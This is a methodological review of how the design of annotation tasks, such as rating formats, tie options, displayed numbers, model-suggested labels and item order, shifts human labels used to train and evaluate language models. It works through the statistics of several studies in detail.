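Bansal and colleagues also asked people to rate two responses shown together, each from 1 to 7. The preferences from these ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. The scale was the same both times, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the disagreement. Seeing a second response may change what people notice about the first, although random error could again account for much of the difference.

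According to the paper's abstract, annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when they compared two responses. But in one of the paper's examples, the comparison group chose a response because it was dense, while the rating group marked the same response down for its density. The two formats probably draw attention to different qualities, but these results do not show which format favours which quality.

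### Whether evaluation favours the format used in training

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. The training labels came from GPT-3.5-Turbo because the human data set was too small. Alpaca-7B generated 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged the chosen responses against those of an older OpenAI model, again in both formats.

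| Human evaluation format | Gain from the reward model trained on ratings | Gain from the reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Separate ratings | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the reward model trained in the same format. They measure gains as increases in win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca-7B response, and with 553 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about four points. The 0.7-point advantage for ratings could therefore easily be chance. The 5.9-point advantage for comparisons is more convincing, though it is only about twice its standard error if the samples are treated as independent.

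Still, the result matters for anyone who chooses between training methods, because evaluators would have seen a clear advantage for comparison data if they compared responses directly, but almost no difference if they rated each response separately.

### What happens when annotators cannot choose a tie

Direct comparisons can separate responses that receive the same score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses on five-point scales, then say which was better and by how much. Annotators could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equal, a rule meant to discourage noncommittal answers. They still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score.

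Unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the same people rated and compared the responses, and they saw both at once. Their preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with the differences in helpfulness scores. This suggests that ratings and comparisons can match well when the same annotators give both in one sitting, though people may have chosen preferences that fitted the scores they had just entered.

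The 45.5% probably overstates how often the annotators could tell tied responses apart. A forced choice makes people guess when they see no difference, and three people guessing between the two "slightly better" options will all choose the same one 25% of the time.

The way Wang and colleagues combined answers could raise the 45.5% figure. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the final preference was the rounded average of the three most similar answers. If four annotators guessed, at least three would pick the same response 62.5% of the time. If five guessed, at least three would always agree, so every pair would appear to have a consistent preference. More than half of the tied pairs ended with no overall preference, so guessing among five annotators does not describe most of the data. But without knowing how many annotators judged each tied pair, we cannot tell how much of the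 45.5% reflects real preferences.

Removing the tie option does not necessarily produce more training data, because researchers may still discard close pairs. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to guess when they saw no difference, then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero and another 10% on which the annotators disagreed too widely. Bansal and colleagues allowed ties but excluded them when they trained a reward model on comparisons, so they also lost many close pairs.

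Wang and colleagues had both ratings and preferences for the same responses, so they could test which format trains a better reward model. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. A model trained on the direction of preferences scored 91.5, and one that also gave more weight to strong preferences scored 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then the weighted preferences raised the score to 93.7. Recording the strength of preferences was worthwhile, at least in this case, but the differences between ratings and preferences are small and come from one benchmark, so they give little reason to treat either format as clearly superior.

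### Question wording and displayed numbers

To tell whether a screen has distorted someone's preference, researchers need to know what the person values. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) therefore taught participants the scoring rules of a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared short sections of different routes.

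People can sensibly judge a section of a route by its score or by the quality of its decisions. Suppose one section takes three moves, collects a coin and ends further from the destination, while another takes three moves directly towards it. The first has a better score, −2 against −3, but the second shows better decisions. The total score within a section is its partial return, while regret measures how far the decisions fall short of the best possible ones. A learning algorithm designed for comparisons of partial returns will misinterpret the answers of people who compare decisions.

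Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other:

- **Displayed numbers:** One group of 39 people saw each section's partial return beside it, another group of 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but both groups shifted clearly towards the measure on their screen.
- **Training:** In groups of ten, participants learned to calculate one of the measures and practised using it. Their preferences also moved clearly towards it. When they had to apply it in a different game, the shift remained for partial return but disappeared for regret, which is harder to calculate.
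- **Question wording:** Groups of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small, and only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift.

Another wording experiment added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had gained. Instead, the answers shifted significantly towards judging the quality of decisions. Designers can evidently change labels by rewording a question without being able to predict how the labels will change.

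The evidence is strongest for the effect of displaying numbers, because the groups were larger and the effect was clear on both measures. The wording results are more tentative. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their tests on individual labels, and each participant gave dozens. One participant who misunderstood a question could therefore affect many labels, so results from groups of nine or ten people are less reliable than the number of labels suggests.

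Chatbot comparisons also differ from the game in that most involve a single response, for which the distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears. The broader lesson about displayed numbers probably still applies. If a screen shows a response's length, the number of sources it cites or the name of the model that wrote it, some annotators are likely to use that information even when the instructions never mention it. This is especially true of a model's own verdict.

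Annotators may also label differently when they know what their labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who believed their answers would train an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they wanted it to follow.

### Clearer instructions and highlighted words

Instructions change labels by specifying which differences count. In revised instructions for Multimodal RewardBench, Yasunaga and colleagues explained that a response could be inadequate without containing a false statement. For example, "this is a photo of a person" would not satisfy a request for a detailed caption. After the revision, unanimous judgments of correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the rate of non-disagreement on which response was better rose from 63% to 75%.

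If every response were either correct or incorrect and annotators made independent errors, the rise in unanimous judgments would mean that each person's error rate had fallen from about 15% to 9%. But this was a before-and-after comparison of pilot rounds, so practice could explain part of the rise. The narrower question could also explain part of it. Yasunaga and colleagues do not report checking whether the labels had become more accurate.

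In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) found that annotator agreement fell after they changed the screen. Six trained annotators had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries of a document. The researchers interviewed them about their difficulties, then built a more readable screen with a highlighting tool. Clicking a word marked it wherever it appeared in the document and the summaries, so annotators could find matching passages quickly.

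The team labelled 500 documents on each screen, with three annotators per document. Average kappa fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. The task changed at the same time, so this does not show that highlighting made the judgments worse. On the new screen, annotators ranked as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one, which took more effort. They were also used to the old screen. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations on the new one, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the fall.

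How much the annotators used the tool also varied widely. Of the 1,836 words the six annotators highlighted, one highlighted 509 and another none. The annotator who never used the tool was the only one whose average agreement with the others did not fall. It rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46. One person is too little evidence to conclude that the tool lowered agreement, but the difference shows why the results need to account for who used it. All six said the tool was useful, though Gooding and colleagues suspect that they felt some pressure to praise it because the company employed them.

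Highlighting could also bias labels without lowering agreement between annotators. Nouns made up 64% of the highlighted words, which suggests that annotators were searching for names and topics. A summary can repeat all the right nouns and still get the relationship between them wrong. If a court rejects a company's appeal in the document but upholds it in the summary, both texts contain "court", "company" and "appeal", so an annotator who relies on the highlights could miss the error.

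The new screen's one clear benefit was the extra information it recorded. Annotators' agreement was related to how often they changed their top choice before submitting. A project could use these changes to identify difficult items, even if the highlighting turned out not to help.

### Whether higher agreement means a better screen

Designers often judge a new screen by whether it makes annotators agree more. That is reasonable when the old screen was confusing. If half the annotators misunderstood a button, replacing it with a clearer one should raise both agreement and accuracy.

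A screen can also raise agreement while lowering accuracy if it gives all annotators the same shortcut. Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Two annotators then agree on 68% of pairs. Now suppose a new screen shows how many sources each response cites, and annotators start choosing the response with more sources, except for independent slips on 5% of pairs. Agreement rises to 90.5%. But if the response with more sources is better on only 70% of pairs, accuracy falls from 80% to 68%.

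In the delivery game experiment, people followed the displayed scores without being told to. The researchers wanted them to, and the scores were correct. The result suggests that annotators may also follow a displayed source count or length, even though these are only loosely related to quality.

Agreement statistics can improve without any change in what annotators do. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on their preference labels with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. It was 0.49 at first, rose to 0.84 after they kept the three most similar answers and removed pairs with widely different ones, and reached 0.88 after they removed pairs with no overall preference. Filtering may well have produced better training data, but crediting the screen layout or the annotators for the higher kappa would be misleading, because it describes the labels that remained.

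The tie option can also change how often annotators agree without changing their judgments. Two people who see no difference between two responses will agree if they can call it a tie, but if they have to choose one and pick at random, they will agree only half the time. Labels collected with a tie button would therefore look more reliable on such pairs, even though the annotators' opinions are the same.

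A project can test whether a screen helps annotators or steers them by including pairs with known answers, some of which are pairs where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer. In the example with source counts, annotators would choose correctly on only 5% of the pairs in which the better response cites fewer sources, compared with 80% on the old screen. Without known answers, the project could show the counts to a random half of the annotators and hide them from the other half. If the first group chose responses with more sources more often than the second, the counts influenced their labels, though someone would still have to judge whether that influence was helpful.

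Subjective labels may have no known answer to check against, and Kern and colleagues could not identify a best layout among their five. They suggest using several layouts in the same project so that the data do not depend on one. This would probably lower agreement, because annotators would see different screens, but it would also let researchers see how the layout influences labels. They cannot see this with a single layout, even if annotators agree closely.

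## Labels given after seeing a model's suggestion

A screen that displays a response's length gives annotators a hint. Some screens go further and display a proposed answer, a practice known as pre-annotation:

1. A language model labels every item.
2. The annotator sees each item with the model's label beside it or already filled in.
3. The annotator accepts the label or replaces it.
4. The project stores the result as a human label, often without a record of what the model proposed.

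Developers hope that checking a suggested label is quicker than choosing one. But annotators may accept labels they would not have chosen themselves, and the project may then use those labels to test the model that suggested them. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), two annotators reviewed a language model's labels for chemistry tutoring dialogues and confirmed or replaced each one. The researchers treated the result as the gold standard and scored the model against it, with average kappas of 0.79 to 0.84.

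### Why labels move towards the suggestion

Anchoring is the pull of a value seen beforehand on a later judgment. Suppose an annotator would rate a response's harmfulness at 40 out of 100, but sees a suggestion of 70 and settles on 55. Researchers often express the size of such a shift as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (suggestion − initial)

Here the weight is 15/30, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the annotator ignored the suggestion, and 1 means they adopted it. Moving towards advice can be reasonable. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which a weight of about 0.5 was generally sensible for independent advice, but people typically gave such advice a weight of only about 0.3.

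Annotators may also accept a suggestion because it saves effort, since agreeing takes one click and disagreeing may mean rereading the item and typing a new answer. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation on data labelling, borrows an explanation from research on people who check the coding of survey answers. According to this explanation, checkers try to limit mental effort, rely on shortcuts, favour sources they trust and expect a system's output to follow some logic.

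Sometimes a model correctly suggests something the annotator missed. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) found in *WhoSaidIt* that language models could help identify cases annotators had overlooked when inferring facts about a speaker from a single sentence. An annotator reading "Je suis végétarienne" might label the speaker as vegetarian but miss that the word's ending also marks her as female.

Researchers cannot tell whether a label has improved from its move towards the model's suggestion alone. They need to compare the label with a correct answer that does not depend on the suggestion.

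### Crowd workers who saw suggested themes

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far suggestions change subjective labels. They recruited 410 crowd workers, who produced over 7,000 annotations of quotes from community conversations. The main data set contained 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, choosing from 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism".

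A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list with a note that the tags came from AI, or highlights on the suggested answers. Schroeder and colleagues repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. They also repeated the control and plain-list conditions with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

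The suggestions did not save time. Annotators in the New York control group averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those who saw GPT-4's suggestions and 91 for those who saw Llama's. But the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for every quote, so the suggestions themselves may not have slowed people down.

Assisted annotators of the New York quotes reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task and the community. The overall failure rate on comprehension checks was 11.6%, with no significant difference between conditions. The checks were easy questions on which nearly all earlier annotators had agreed, so they would have caught only basic misunderstandings.

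The effect on the labels was large. The table gives the average share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the annotators also applied to the New York quotes:

| Annotators required to apply the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting produced the most unanimous acceptance, at 38%.

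This shift could change a study's conclusions. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators identified "Basing decisions on data" as a motivation in only 4 of the 200 quotes. With a plain list of GPT-4's suggestions, a majority identified it in 19. A health department that relied on the assisted labels might decide to publish more statistics, although the unassisted labels contained little evidence that data had motivated people.

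Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of majority labels. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds. GPT-4's average score rose from 0.47 against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the labels its suggestions had influenced. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79. On one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The models' labels were the same in both calculations, so the scores rose only because the reference labels changed.

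Some of the changed labels may have been improvements. Unassisted annotators had low to medium agreement, so errors in their majority labels probably lowered the models' original scores. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed more with each other (0.62) than with the unassisted crowd, which suggests that both models may have interpreted the themes in a way that people did not. Community workers who had written the list of themes also labelled quotes from the conversations. Comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs would help show which set was closer to the intended meaning.

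### Planted errors in emissions data

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025; also part of Beck's dissertation) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. On each of ten screens, workers saw a table from a report and a value "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the values by hand, so they knew which were wrong.

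The researchers randomly varied whether annotators who rejected a value had to enter the right one, whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They scored only the last seven screens, four of which contained a wrong value.

When annotators had to enter a correction, they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Overall accuracy was 68% with required corrections and 66% without, and a regression that controlled for annotators' characteristics found no clear difference. Neither figure is much higher than the 57% that an annotator would have scored by rejecting every value.

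The bonus and the accuracy of the first three values had no clear effect, but annotators who had expressed a more favourable view of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did. This is a correlation, and fewer than half of the annotators had taken the survey, so it does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their work.

How often annotators caught an error depended heavily on its type:

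| Error in the suggested value | Caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Value that broke the rules for what to report | 31% |

Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions caused annotators to miss errors, or how many people would have made the same mistakes alone. The results for one table suggest that difficulty played a large part. The suggested value was correct, but recognising this required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of annotators accepted it.

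### Suggestions shown to pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, which is hard to do by eye. The participants did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

Estimates made with the AI were closer to the reference values on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. The results were less encouraging for judging whether a sample contained at least 25% tumour cells, the threshold for a particular genetic test. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments (7%), a participant moved from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate was. In 29, a participant moved from the wrong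 side to the correct side, where the AI's estimate was.

The denominator of the 7% includes cases where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the chance that a wrong suggestion misleads an expert who would otherwise be right must be higher. However, some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Someone who first estimates 27% could easily say 23% two weeks later, and no group repeated the task unaided.

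The same problem affects the measure of anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues modelled the final estimate as a weighted combination of the participant's first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). A participant's second unaided estimate and a reasonably good AI's estimate would both tend to be near the true value, so the statistical model could give the AI some weight even if nobody had seen its estimate.

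More experienced participants stayed closer to their own first estimates. Reliance on the AI, measured from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience. At that rate, the most experienced group would score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, so experience seems to reduce the influence of suggestions without removing it.

In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists edited a language model's drafts of the facts extracted from 893 written pathology reports. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts. Kappa between the pathologists was only 0.015 higher on average with the drafts, and it was unchanged in 72 of 93 comparisons. Chow and colleagues concluded that the drafts had not systematically anchored the pathologists.

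That conclusion goes further than the evidence. If both pathologists would have recorded stage II on their own but accepted the model's stage III, they would agree perfectly with or without the draft. A more direct test would check whether each pathologist's labels match the model's draft more often when the pathologist has seen it. The drafts may have done little harm, because copying a stated fact from a report leaves less room for influence than judging a theme or estimating a percentage. But Chow and colleagues used the assisted labels as the reference when they calculated the model's 92.0% accuracy, so any influence from the drafts could have inflated that figure.

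### How a model's score rises without better answers

Suppose a model labels 1,000 items and is right on 700. Annotators accept those 700 labels and correct 225 of the 300 wrong ones, but adopt the other 75. If the project treats all the final labels as correct, the model appears to be right on 775 items. Its measured accuracy is 77.5%, although its true accuracy is still 70%. In general,

measured accuracy = a + q(1 − a)

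where a is the model's true accuracy and q is the share of its wrong suggestions that annotators adopt. If they adopted half of them, the model would score 85%.

A rival model would not get the same benefit. Suppose each item has two possible labels and the rival is also right on 70% of items, but its errors are independent of the first model's. It would match 647.5 of the 925 correct reference labels on average and 22.5 of the 75 wrong ones, for a score of 67%. The first model would appear 10.5 points better, although the two are equally accurate.

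A majority vote of five reviewers may not help much. If each reviewer independently adopts a wrong suggestion 25% of the time, the first model's score falls to 73.1%, but if all five adopt the same 75 wrong suggestions, it stays at 77.5%. The second case may be more realistic for errors that take specialist knowledge to spot, since most of Beck and colleagues' annotators missed the same kind of mistake.

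Annotators can also wrongly reject correct suggestions. If they did so on 35 of the 700 correct items in the example, the measured accuracy would fall to 74%. This is closer to the true 70%, even though errors in the reference labels would rise from 75 to 110, so a plausible score does not prove that the labels are sound.

### Ways to detect the influence of suggestions

Projects can check for this influence in several ways, which differ in cost and in what they reveal:

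| Method | Main cost | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a label before revealing the suggestion | Full labelling time plus a second look | Changes made after each suggestion |
| Show suggestions on a random subset of items | Any time the suggestions would have saved on the rest | The average shift towards the suggestions |
| Plant wrong suggestions on items with known answers | Preparing the items and paying people to check them | How often annotators accept particular errors |
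| Store the first and final labels | Very little storage, but the first label must come from somewhere | Which labels changed, and in which direction |

Asking annotators to label each item before they see the model's suggestion gives the clearest evidence about individual items, and these first labels can serve as a reference free of the model's influence. However, it loses any time the suggestions would have saved. Some projects prefer to keep the suggestions. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels, tried labelling without them, then went back to checking for another 160 texts.

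In a study by Gao and colleagues, annotators labelled sentences independently, and a senior expert later reviewed selected cases where the language model's label differed from theirs. This can catch oversights, but it can also bias the labels towards the model's. With yes-or-no labels, changing a label that differs from the model's always makes it match, while errors that the annotator and the model share go unnoticed. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by also auditing random items and by keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

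Showing suggestions on a random subset costs less, and the project can score the model on the remaining items, whose labels its suggestions did not influence. This unassisted set needs to be fairly large. With 200 items and a true accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about six points, so a rise of 7.5 points would be barely detectable. With 1,000 items, the margin is about three points. Comparing the assisted and unassisted sets shows the average shift, but not which assisted labels are wrong.

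A project can plant errors in the model's suggestions to test whether annotators check them. These errors should resemble the model's own mistakes, because a project that planted only misspelt numbers in the emissions task would have concluded that annotators caught 82% of errors. Planting errors might make people distrust good suggestions, although three wrong values at the start had no clear effect on later judgments in that experiment. Some items should have correct suggestions, to show whether annotators make needless changes, and a random group of annotators should see the same items without suggestions. Before using the data, the project must correct any planted errors that annotators accepted.

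Keeping every version of a label lets researchers check later who changed what. *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting*, another part of Beck's dissertation, describes a data set that stores the values from a language model, non-experts and experts in separate columns. In 97% of cases, experts chose a value that one of the non-experts had given. Such records don't show whether an annotator who left a label unchanged had checked it carefully or simply clicked "accept".

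For a test set, independent labels are usually worth the extra cost, because even a small shift towards the model's suggestions can distort a comparison between models. For a large training set, a project could show annotators suggestions on most items, put deliberate errors in some of those suggestions, and have a random subset of items labelled without them. If the two sets of labels differ noticeably, experts can review a sample of each without seeing the suggestions, to find out whether the suggestions corrected mistakes or introduced them.

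## The order of items and the position of responses

Earlier items can anchor a judgment in much the same way as a model's suggestion. An annotator who has just read ten vicious messages may let a rude one pass that they would have flagged at the start of the day. How long the annotator has been working also affects the label. Order matters within a single comparison too, because one response has to come first on the screen, and annotators may favour a response for its position even in the first pair they see.

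### Patterns that different explanations predict

Suppose an annotator rates 200 chatbot replies for safety in one sitting. Their ratings could depend on order for several reasons:

| Explanation | What happens | Pattern in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | A very unsafe reply makes the next one look mild | Ratings move away from the quality of the previous item |
| Assimilation | The annotator starts from the last rating and adjusts too little | Ratings move towards the previous rating |
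| Gambler's fallacy | After several "safe" labels, the annotator feels that an "unsafe" one is due | Labels alternate more often than the items warrant |
| Fatigue | The annotator reads less carefully | Mistakes on items with known answers increase, then drop after a break |
| Learning | The annotator gets better at applying the criteria | Mistakes on items with known answers decrease and stay low |
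| Shifting standards | The annotator becomes stricter or more lenient | One label becomes more common, but the ranking of items hardly changes |

Some of these patterns look alike. For example, if "unsafe" labels become rarer during a session, the annotator may have become more lenient, or may be tired and choosing "safe" because it is easier. Items with known answers can help tell the two apart.

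*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) includes an interview in which one annotator described a contrast effect. The task was to score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, the annotator felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, so estimating the size of any effect requires other data.

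### Fifty tweets in a fixed order

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for changes over a session in the tweet data set with five screen layouts. Its 908 annotators each labelled a batch of up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, producing 44,550 annotations. The researchers assigned tweets to batches at random and shuffled each batch, so hateful tweets should have been about equally common at every position in a batch.

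Annotators nevertheless applied both labels less often as they went on. They were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to call the last tweet hateful than the first, and about 4.5 points less likely to call it offensive.

The design makes it hard to say that the order caused this. The researchers shuffled each batch only once, and all 15 annotators of a batch saw the same sequence. Each tweet therefore appeared in only one position, so no analysis can compare annotators' labels for the same tweet early and late in a batch. There were 60 batches, so only 60 tweets came first and another 60 came last. The shuffle could have put slightly more offensive tweets near the start by chance.

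The published standard errors are about what one would expect if all 44,550 labels were independent, but the 15 labels of each tweet are correlated. The agreement figures for this data set imply a correlation between any two labels of the same tweet of roughly 0.4 for offensive language and 0.3 for hate speech. With those correlations, the standard error of the change from first to last is about 2.0 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. The 4.5-point fall for offensive language is still a little more than twice its standard error, but the 2.8-point fall for hate speech could easily be chance. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that a failure of randomisation might explain the slopes.

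Comparisons between the layouts avoid this problem because every layout used the same sequence of tweets. When annotators answered both questions about each tweet, with the offensive language question first, offensive labels fell by about 6.8 points over the batch. When annotators went through all the tweets for hate speech and then again for offensive language, offensive labels fell by less than one point. The tweets cannot explain the difference between these declines, though they are the two most different of five results. A second pass does not always reduce the decline, since hate speech labels fell most, by about 5.8 points, when annotators assigned them on the second pass.

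Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the main cause, but they cannot test this with their data. The tweets had no known correct labels, so the decline could also mean that annotators learned to tell crude tweets from offensive ones. Fifty tweets is a short session compared with commercial labelling, and a longer one might produce larger effects.

A shared order also makes order effects hard to see in agreement statistics. Suppose half of fresh annotators would call a certain tweet offensive, but only 40% would after labelling 49 others. Two fresh annotators would agree on this tweet 50% of the time, and two who had already labelled 49 others would agree 52% of the time. Agreement rises slightly even though the labels have moved away from what fresh annotators think. If each annotator had a different order, some would reach the tweet early and others late, and the change would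 show up as disagreement.

### Falling agreement over several weeks

Effects that are small over 50 items might become serious over thousands. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. They worked through seven batches of 500 between March and May. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

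Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected that the students had begun to label on autopilot. Runs of the same label averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training round and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches, and the trend was clear for two of the three students. But run length also depends on the mix of labels. In the final data set, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and a random sequence with that mix would average runs of 1.6. With only 5% positive tweets and the rest evenly split, the average would be 1.8 even if the annotator read every tweet carefully. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch would provide the right baseline.

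Annotation speed was a poor indicator of disagreement. The students' average time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest drop came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets they agreed on.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets they labelled within one minute of each other and 0.65 for the 2,148 they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend setting annotators a time limit for each batch.

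That may be sensible, but the figures do not show that timing caused the difference. The students spread the later batches over more days, partly because of coursework and tests, so anything else that changed during the project would also have lowered agreement on those tweets. Three people who reach the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times probably coordinated when they worked, though timestamps cannot show whether they also talked. Near-perfect agreement is surprising in a task where negative and neutral tweets were often hard to tell apart, so some of the labels may not have been independent.

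Hidden repeats in a random order give a cleaner test of drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that one annotator changed the label to "annoying" on three repeated sentences and away from it on four, while the other changed two to "annoying" and none away. These changes suggest no strong trend, but they are too few to rule out a modest one. The second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches of sentences from recent papers. Because the rate was flat within each batch and the annotator labelled the batches on different days, the rise looks more like a change of standards between sessions than fatigue. Sentences from different groups of papers came in random order, so the change should have affected all the groups about equally, which makes comparisons between groups safer than the overall rate.

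### The pull of the previous item

In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) tested whether a crowd worker's label depended on the label they had just given. They used several older data sets and controlled for the correct answer, which was usually an expert's label.

Workers alternated too often in two tasks with yes-or-no answers. In the first, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and in the second, which of two events happened first. Among workers who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, the coefficient on the previous label was −0.17 in the first task and −0.57 in the second. With a coefficient of −0.57, a worker has a 43% chance of repeating the last label on an item that would otherwise be 50-50. Mathur and colleagues attribute the alternation to either contrast or the gambler's fallacy. The gambler's fallacy seems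 more likely for the order of events, since it is hard to see how one pair of events would make the next pair look reversed.

Ratings of machine translations showed the opposite pattern. Workers used a 100-point scale to rate how well each translation preserved the meaning, and each score tended towards the previous one. Among good workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by only 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among workers whose data had failed quality checks. The effect among good workers also shrank from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third. If tired workers rely more on their previous score, fatigue should have increased the effect, so the workers were probably still settling on how to use the scale at the start.

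Averaging scores from more workers did little to remove the effect of the preceding translation. Individual scores were 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-quality translation than after a low-quality one, and the average of 15 workers' scores was still 0.12 higher. The workers all saw the translations in the same order, so their scores shifted in the same direction.

These gaps are larger than the gap of about 0.07 that a coefficient of 0.03 would produce between the top and bottom thirds. The coefficient is probably too small, because the regression used the workers' average score to measure a translation's quality, and that average already included any shift they shared. But the gaps may be too large, because good translations could have followed other good ones by chance.

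Mathur and colleagues found no clear dependence between successive scores for the same emotion when workers rated news headlines. This may be because workers gave six other ratings between one anger score and the next, or because the data set was small.

### A regression for place and previous item

A project can look for both kinds of order effect with one regression:

label = annotator's usual level + b × quality of this item + c × place in the session + d × label of the previous item + random error

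The term c measures steady change over the session, and d measures the effect of the previous item. A single value of c can represent only linear change, so the model could miss the pattern of an annotator who learns quickly over the first ten items and then slowly tires. Separate terms for the beginning, middle and end of the session would be more flexible.

Using the previous label as a predictor can make a regression show assimilation where there is none, because both labels come from the same person in the same state of mind. Suppose an annotator answers "unsafe" 60% of the time during a strict half of the session and 40% of the time during a lenient half, and no item influences the next. An "unsafe" label is more likely to come from the strict half, so the label after it is "unsafe" 52% of the time, compared with 48% after a "safe" label.

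Estimating the annotator's usual level from the same short sequence causes the opposite problem. If one label is above the annotator's average, the others must be below it on average. Even if the labels are independent, this produces a correlation between neighbours of −0.11 with ten labels and −0.01 with 100. Mathur and colleagues avoided this in the yes-or-no tasks by leaving out the current label when they calculated each worker's usual rate.

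Researchers can more safely use the previous item's quality instead of its label, with quality measured by experts or by annotators who saw the items in other orders. If the order is random, that quality is unrelated to how strict or lenient the annotator is at the time. A negative d then suggests contrast and a positive d suggests assimilation. To look for the gambler's fallacy, researchers could compare cases where previous items of the same quality received different labels, though a change in the annotator's mood could still mislead them.

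### When the original order carries meaning

Random order removes useful context when items belong together. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) cut recordings of 28 people talking about their lives into 2,574 clips. Crowd workers rated how excited and positive the speaker sounded. One group heard clips from different speakers in random order, and another heard the clips from each monologue in their original order.

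Ratings given in the original order were closer to the speakers' own than ratings given in random order. For recordings made when the speakers were not under exam stress, the average gap was 1.67 instead of 1.82 for excitement and 1.12 instead of 1.20 for positivity. Workers agreed with one another slightly more when the order was random, so choosing the order by agreement would have produced labels further from what the speakers reported.

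But the speakers had rated themselves only once per monologue. Workers who heard a monologue in order may have formed a general impression and given all its clips similar ratings. Their ratings would then be closer to the speaker's single rating without being more accurate for any particular clip.

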